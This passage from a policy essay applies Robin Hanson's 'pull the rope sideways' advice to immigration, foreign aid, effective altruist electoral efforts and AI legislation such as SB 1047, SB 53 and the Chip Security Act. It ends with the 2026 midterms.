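Stapp told the McKinsey Global Institute that after Brexit, Britain took in roughly the same number of immigrants but favoured more skilled people, and hostility to immigration plummeted. He wants a similar shift in the United States, "to build public trust, to then over time increase the rate of immigration". Someone who wants less immigration could reasonably see the shift towards skilled immigrants as part of a plan to increase immigration. In 2019 Hanson advised insisting that one has no such covert aim, which Stapp couldn't honestly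 do.

Much of the Institute for Progress's agenda doesn't hold the total number of immigrants fixed. The institute looks for visa routes that officials could use more without a new law, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability. It argued that business groups had neglected these routes because they preferred to ask for more H-1B visas, which tie workers to one company. These proposals are cross-partisan on a contested subject, but some of them would increase immigration.

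President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included several changes of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness* lists new guidance on O-1A visas and a review of the occupations for which employers can skip part of the green card process. Trump repealed the order, and his own didn't loosen immigration rules, as PYMNTS reported. Repeal doesn't automatically reverse everything agencies have already done under an order, but it shows the weakness of changes that don't need a vote in Congress, since a later president can undo them without one.

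### Does disagreement mean that nobody knows?

O'Gara's point about half the country would be a good one if voters had each studied the question independently, because an even split would then suggest that the arguments were close. But Hanson thinks people take positions largely to show loyalty. If he is right, an even split mostly reflects the size of the two coalitions, and parties competing for a majority tend to end up with about half the vote each. We can't conclude from an even split that the answer is unknowable.

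That shouldn't reassure partisans much. Someone who got an opinion from their coalition has no better evidence for it than people who got the opposite opinion from theirs. Effective altruists have particular reason to worry because only about 3% of them identified as right-wing in 2022, which left few people to challenge the majority's political assumptions.

Some disagreements are also about values. Two people may agree that a $1 billion aid programme would save 200,000 lives and still disagree about whether to fund it, because one thinks a government owes more to its own citizens. An effective altruist who counts all lives equally learns nothing about the programme's effects from that opposition.

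The sideways half of the argument also has a problem, because few people have looked for flaws in an obscure proposal. Suppose one in ten untested ideas would make things better and the rest would make things worse. A careful reader approves 80% of the good ideas and, by mistake, 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the reader approves 80 good ones and 180 bad ones, so an approved idea has only a 31% chance of being good. In the expected-gain model, an idea with less than a 50% chance of being good does harm on average. If a pilot study of the same reliability then tests the approved ideas, 64 good ones and 36 bad ones remain, and the chance rises to 64%.

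A sideways puller has to arrange some of the checking that opponents would do on a contested issue. Stapp, for instance, suggested funding a random sample of grant applications that had narrowly failed, then comparing the results with those of applications that had narrowly succeeded. Watney told Zhang something similar about the NSF's labs: "It's not a true experiment unless there's some way for the thing to fail".

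### The aid cuts and the case for taking a side

For years foreign aid looked like a safe cause for people who wanted to avoid party politics. George W. Bush started PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, and it had supporters in both parties. Then in early 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main US aid agency. In March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the administration was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes.

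O'Gara was right that nobody would filibuster malaria nets, but he was thinking of nets that charities hand out, which private donors can buy without asking Congress. Government aid needs taxpayers' money every year and an administration willing to spend it, and in 2025 the administration stopped much of the spending. A cause that few people oppose may also have few people prepared to defend it. That matters most when the administration wants the change, because defenders of existing policies usually lost such fights in the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues.

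In August 2025 effective altruists debated on the EA Forum whether their nonpartisan norms had become too harmful. The case against the norms was that a few politicians probably mattered more to the movement's causes than anyone else did, and members hardly discussed them in public. As a result, research that depended on politics didn't get done, and the movement understood the US government poorly. This was mainly an argument for analyzing politics openly, and most members could accept it and remain nonpartisan.

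Others wanted to go further and fight Trump directly. Their argument depends on how much the outcome of an election matters. In September 2024, after an hour or two of research, one effective altruist had estimated that electing Kamala Harris would send about $16 billion more to international aid over four years than electing Trump. By that estimate, a $10 million donation would pay for itself in expected extra aid if it raised her chance of winning by about 0.06 percentage points.

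The contest model gives a rough idea of whether that is plausible. If each side spends $2 billion, another $10 million raises one side's chance of winning by about 0.12 percentage points. The donation is then worth making if the other side matches less than half of it. The model probably overstates the donation's effect, since most voters already know what they think of presidential candidates. A dollar of government aid may also do less good than a dollar given to the best charities. On the other hand, the estimate assumed that Trump would return to the aid spending of his first term, so it missed the scale of the actual cuts, and elections decide much more than aid. Whether the donation is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody knows well, but small odds alone don't make it a bad use of money. Stapp himself thinks a 5% chance of getting an immigration provision into law can be worth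 pursuing.

In the 2025 debate, several people replied that elections were too crowded for the movement's money to make much difference. One thought that even if the movement had done everything it could, it wouldn't have stopped Trump and would have antagonised him. It was also unclear what would have prevented the aid cuts once he had won. Persuading more members of Congress to support foreign aid might have done almost nothing, while a friend of Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting drive, might have achieved something.

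The movement had already tried electoral politics. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy, ran for Congress in Oregon with pandemic prevention as a central aim. Donors connected with effective altruism, mainly a campaign group funded by Bankman-Fried, helped make his primary campaign one of the best funded in American history. He lost the Democratic primary with about half as many votes as the winner.

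Flynn's supporters had argued that even a less than 1% chance of getting Biden's $65 billion pandemic plan through Congress would justify the effort. They seem to have given too little thought to how a new member would get the plan passed. Only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the previous Congress were the lead sponsor of a bill that passed. Flynn would have had no vote in the Senate, and forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House. One effective altruist quoted Hanson in arguing that the movement should try to influence existing politicians instead, because running candidates would create opposition to effective altruism where none had existed.

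Flynn's defeat shows how a sideways aim can run into opposition when someone pursues it by running for office. Hardly anyone was campaigning against pandemic prevention, but other people wanted the seat, and his wealthy backers gave critics something to attack. One defeat can't show that elections are always a bad investment.

The risk of losing access gives some organisations a stronger reason than others to stay out. If the Institute for Progress had campaigned against Trump in 2024, Watney would probably have found it harder to interest the new administration in X-Labs. A private donor with no business in Washington has less to lose. But the movement can't entirely separate its organisations from its donors. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was among the ten largest donors in the 2024 elections and has repeatedly supported Democrats, so a suspicious Republican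 already has reason to think effective altruism is on the Democrats' side.

Staying out of campaigns still looks sensible for most of the movement's organisations, but avoiding political discussion doesn't. One suggestion in the 2025 debate was that effective altruists could have planned for large aid cuts before they happened. Donors might have worked out which HIV clinics and malaria programmes to rescue first. They could have done this without supporting either candidate, but they would have had to talk openly about what one of them was likely to do.

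## Does the advice work for AI policy?

AI had no place in party politics when Hanson published his post in 2007, so almost any proposal about it would have been sideways. Since then, a contested axis has formed between accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly under few rules, and people who want stricter rules or slower development, often because they fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Critics call the second group safetyists or doomers.

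The axis follows the party divide only loosely. The Trump administration favours light regulation and has pressed state legislatures not to pass AI laws. But Anton Leicht, in *Failing the Future* (2026), expects anti-AI populists to do well in both parties' presidential primaries in 2028. He imagines a moderate having to answer either the Republican Josh Hawley or the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on whether to pause AI. An EA Forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, a share that must include many voters from both parties.

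Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the fight has made both camps less observant. In *Turning a Blind Eye* (October 2025), he argued that each camp watches only the other's most prominent moves. Safetyists worried about the accelerationists' new campaign groups, while accelerationists worried about SB 53, a California transparency law that Ball considers fairly harmless and in many ways good. The essay is mainly about a series of AI laws that got much less attention and could hold back innovation if enforced.

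Ball's account supports Hanson's view that most people fight over a few issues. But Ball also thinks that "protectors of the status quo" are busy in the areas few people watch, much like the managers in Culpepper's study of takeover rules. And the laws Ball dislikes benefited from the kind of inattention that Hanson recommends looking for.

### Sideways ideas, with and without Hanson

Few writers on AI policy cite Hanson, but a commenter on the LessWrong rope test applied his tug-of-war image to AI. The commenter suggested that someone could join a group that wants to restrict AI and ask for a public record of how companies use their large clusters of AI chips. Such a record would make a dangerous project harder to hide without changing how much AI development the law allows.

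In *Nudging Polarization* (2023), Jeff Kaufman makes a related argument, though he doesn't mention Hanson or AI. He observes that neutral ideas often end up belonging to one party, as Covid vaccination did in the United States. He would have preferred liberals to favour the new mRNA vaccines and conservatives the more traditional ones, because more people on both sides would then have had a vaccine they liked. He advises pushing one version of a policy hard and leaving the other versions for opponents to claim.

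The same approach could work for AI. If Democrats wanted a federal agency to audit AI companies and Republicans wanted licensed private auditors, the parties could fight over who does the auditing, and someone would audit the companies either way. Kaufman tries to give people a less harmful fight, whereas Hanson's puller tries to avoid the fight altogether. Kaufman admits that nobody can choose how an issue will divide the parties.

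In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) addressed a different quarrel, between "doomers" who fear catastrophe and "ethicists" who worry about present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. They listed measures that both groups could support, including outside audits, a public system for tracking AI incidents, and clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm. These measures are sideways to that quarrel, but most would mean more regulation, and Arnold and Toner expected the industry to fight them. Their proposals to hire more AI experts into government and to improve the science of measuring AI systems are closer to what Hanson had in mind, because a government could use both whether it wanted many rules or few.

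Another LessWrong commenter expects AI to become a partisan issue by 2028, whatever campaigners do, because the public will pay more attention to it. The commenter advises delaying that attention for as long as possible and meanwhile passing bipartisan bills in the manner of Secret Congress.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote both of the state's main AI safety bills. The first, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

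The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 by roughly three to one in each house. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the US House. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, not for how risky their uses were. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto in the podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*.

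Two months later, Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that most of the bill's vocal critics had kept opposing it even after Wiener made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective against the next safety bill, because they now knew each other and knew which arguments to use.

Newsom signed the next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener had left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the general duty to prevent catastrophes. The AI company Anthropic endorsed the bill, though several industry groups still opposed it.

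SB 53 was mainly a smaller pull on the same rope, because it added duties for developers without removing any. A sideways pull would have left their overall burden unchanged, perhaps by also removing an old reporting rule that cost them as much as the new one. The bill was partly sideways in that Wiener moved from punishing harm to requiring companies to publish information, which either camp can use. If the companies' reports reveal few dangers, accelerationists will have better evidence against stricter rules.

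The bill's modest size probably helped it pass, but so did Governor Newsom's support. After the veto, he had asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. SB 53 followed that advice, which gave him a reason to sign it. This fits the finding of Baumgartner and colleagues that an administration's position matters more than opposition from interest groups.

Leicht thinks safety advocates should have spent more of their early effort on building institutions. Governments met much less resistance when they founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, than when they proposed regulation. Founding one is a good example of a sideways pull, since it doesn't commit anyone to a particular amount of regulation. Some opponents of the Biden administration's wider AI policy still opposed the American institute. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its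 name in 2025 but kept it open.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters check where their chips end up. It leaves the legal limits on chip sales unchanged and tries to enforce them better. It is also sideways to the fight over how fast to develop AI. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supports it as a way of "winning the AI Arms Race", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Someone who wants to slow AI down could support it too, because a government that doesn't know where the chips are can't limit what people do with them.

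Both parties strongly supported the Chip Security Act. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists four Republicans and four Democrats as the original House sponsors in May 2025, led by the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. In March 2026 the House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

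Chip makers still resisted. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" devices on chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, belongs to the association. Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. If he is right, the industry had other reasons for opposing the bill besides doubts about feasibility.

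The industry didn't stay united. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies backed the bill, arguing that better checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The bill also became milder. As introduced, it required chips to carry technology that could verify their location, with an initial deadline of 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. By November 2026, the draft allowed data centre inspections or written assurances from companies as alternatives to a signal from the chip.

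Publicity seems to have helped the bill. A week before the committee vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) said the case had given the effort new urgency. In a letter about export enforcement, Senator Tom Cotton's office cited past smuggling cases to argue for the bill. In November, a national-security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made chip exports front-page news. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) said the scandal had renewed momentum for the legislation.

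A useful comparison is an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. In 2025 senators tried to put it into the annual defence bill, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders to object. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support and that Congress left it out. The Chip Security Act had an advantage besides publicity, because its sponsors could point out that the administration's own AI plan recommended checking where chips were. Still, the two cases fit Culpepper's finding that business loses power as the public pays more attention, and they count against the advice to keep AI issues quiet.

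The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects were good. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the defence bill on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) described this as his first sign of support. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to add the text. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that supports stronger AI rules, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass.

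The proposal's success has made it less of a sideways pull. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that since July, senators have planned to pass it together with two other bills. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Supporting either one means taking a side on how much technology China should get. A lawmaker who likes the tracking rules but wants to sell China more chips now has to accept or reject the whole package.

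### The question sideways measures leave open

Many people who fear advanced AI object that the contested question is the one that matters. If companies are about to build something that could kill everyone, a government does not solve the problem by tracking all the chips while allowing the project to continue.

The EA Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that opponents probably won't let any worthwhile safety law pass, given how much opposition even SB 1047 provoked, and that there is little to gain from modest requests. It calls for making a pause in AI development a serious option. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) complains that AI policy groups worry too much about looking respectable. He thinks most politicians and members of the public have never heard the case for preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more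 capable than people.

A LessWrong user called robo made a similar complaint in *Our current big stupid*. Researchers who feared AI had spent a decade studying how to build it safely and had neglected the obvious alternative of asking governments to ban dangerous systems. When the public turned out to be more receptive than they had expected, they had no plan. robo expects a moment when 40% of people believe AI could really take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population is losing its jobs every month, and fears the movement will again be unprepared.

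Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November report in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which in Hanson's metaphor is still pulling along the rope rather than sideways.

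Hanson's pessimism about contested axes comes from old disputes such as the one over taxes, where almost everyone has already picked a side. AI may be different. Holly Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalls experts telling her, when she started the campaign group PauseAI US, that a pause was all but impossible. Less than three years later, she writes, the idea is moving quickly into mainstream debate. (AI companies deserve some of the credit, since their products did much to make people worry.)

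With the invented numbers used earlier in the expected-gain model, the stakes on the contested axis had to be 500 times as high for a pull there to match the sideways pull's gain of 0.02. Now suppose someone is 70% sure, rather than 52%, that AI development should slow down, and thinks this young issue is ten times easier to move. The stakes then need to be only five times as high, because (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 5 × 0.01 is also 0.02. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously will think the stakes are higher than that. Hanson could still ask what justifies the 70%.

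Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that quiet work has drawbacks too, because years of closed-door meetings with officials made the public distrust AI safety groups without winning the laws those groups wanted. It recommends joining forces with people who worry about jobs, children and data centres. Leicht told Transformer that such a movement might drop extinction risk to please everyone else. A poll the essay cites supports both views. Extinction risk came last among AI concerns in every demographic group, so a campaign on extinction alone would struggle to attract many people, and those who joined a broader movement for other reasons might not insist on addressing it.

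The best reply on Hanson's behalf is that technical groundwork is useful whichever side wins. A government enforcing a ban needs a way to tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden system, and a government that prefers light regulation needs a way to tell when it isn't working. The suggestions robo makes are largely for this sort of groundwork. He wants people to study chip supply chains and where a government could block them. He believes control should be feasible because making AI chips is hundreds of times harder than enriching uranium. Someone could do that research now without first persuading 40% of the public.

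Groundwork isn't perfectly neutral, though. Reliable chip tracking would make a pause easier to enforce, so an accelerationist might oppose it. Tracking would also help companies sell more chips abroad, if the six that signed the letter are right. Both sides can gain from such tools, but they may not gain equally. And having the tools doesn't make anyone want to use them, so somebody still has to argue about the main question.

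### After the 2026 midterms

The campaign for the November 2026 elections looked a lot like Hanson's tug-of-war. Investors and AI executives funded a group called Leading the Future to support candidates who opposed strict AI regulation. Transformer wrote that by spring the group had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. Supporters of regulation responded with Public First, which aimed to raise $50 million. Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* described Public First's money as coming to cancel out Leading the Future's. Leicht complained that the two camps were spending millions in the same few districts and reducing a complicated subject to a question of for or against.

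One target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in Manhattan who was responsible for New York's AI safety law, which Leicht considers moderate. The attacks raised his profile and brought him donations. Leicht thought in the spring that Bores might well lose, but that Leading the Future had already damaged its own strategy, which was to make other politicians afraid of regulating AI. That strategy works only if everyone agrees that the group's money decides races. But in *The Flood*, also from 2026, Leicht wrote that high-profile industry spending had led candidates to avoid commenting on AI altogether.

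Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, although AI seemed to have decided few races. It said strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

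This attention makes it harder to keep AI bills quiet, but it may also change what the main fight is about. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht predicts that as more voters care about AI, accelerationists and safetyists will both become marginal within their own coalitions. If the parties spend 2027 arguing over jobs and electricity prices, questions such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or which incidents a company must report could be sideways again.

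Such details will matter more if Congress is about to legislate. Leicht expects politicians who have put off AI policy to rush to find ready-made proposals, and he warns accelerationists that their opponents are writing most of them. Someone who spends the next year drafting a good incident-reporting rule may therefore find a senator who wants to use it.
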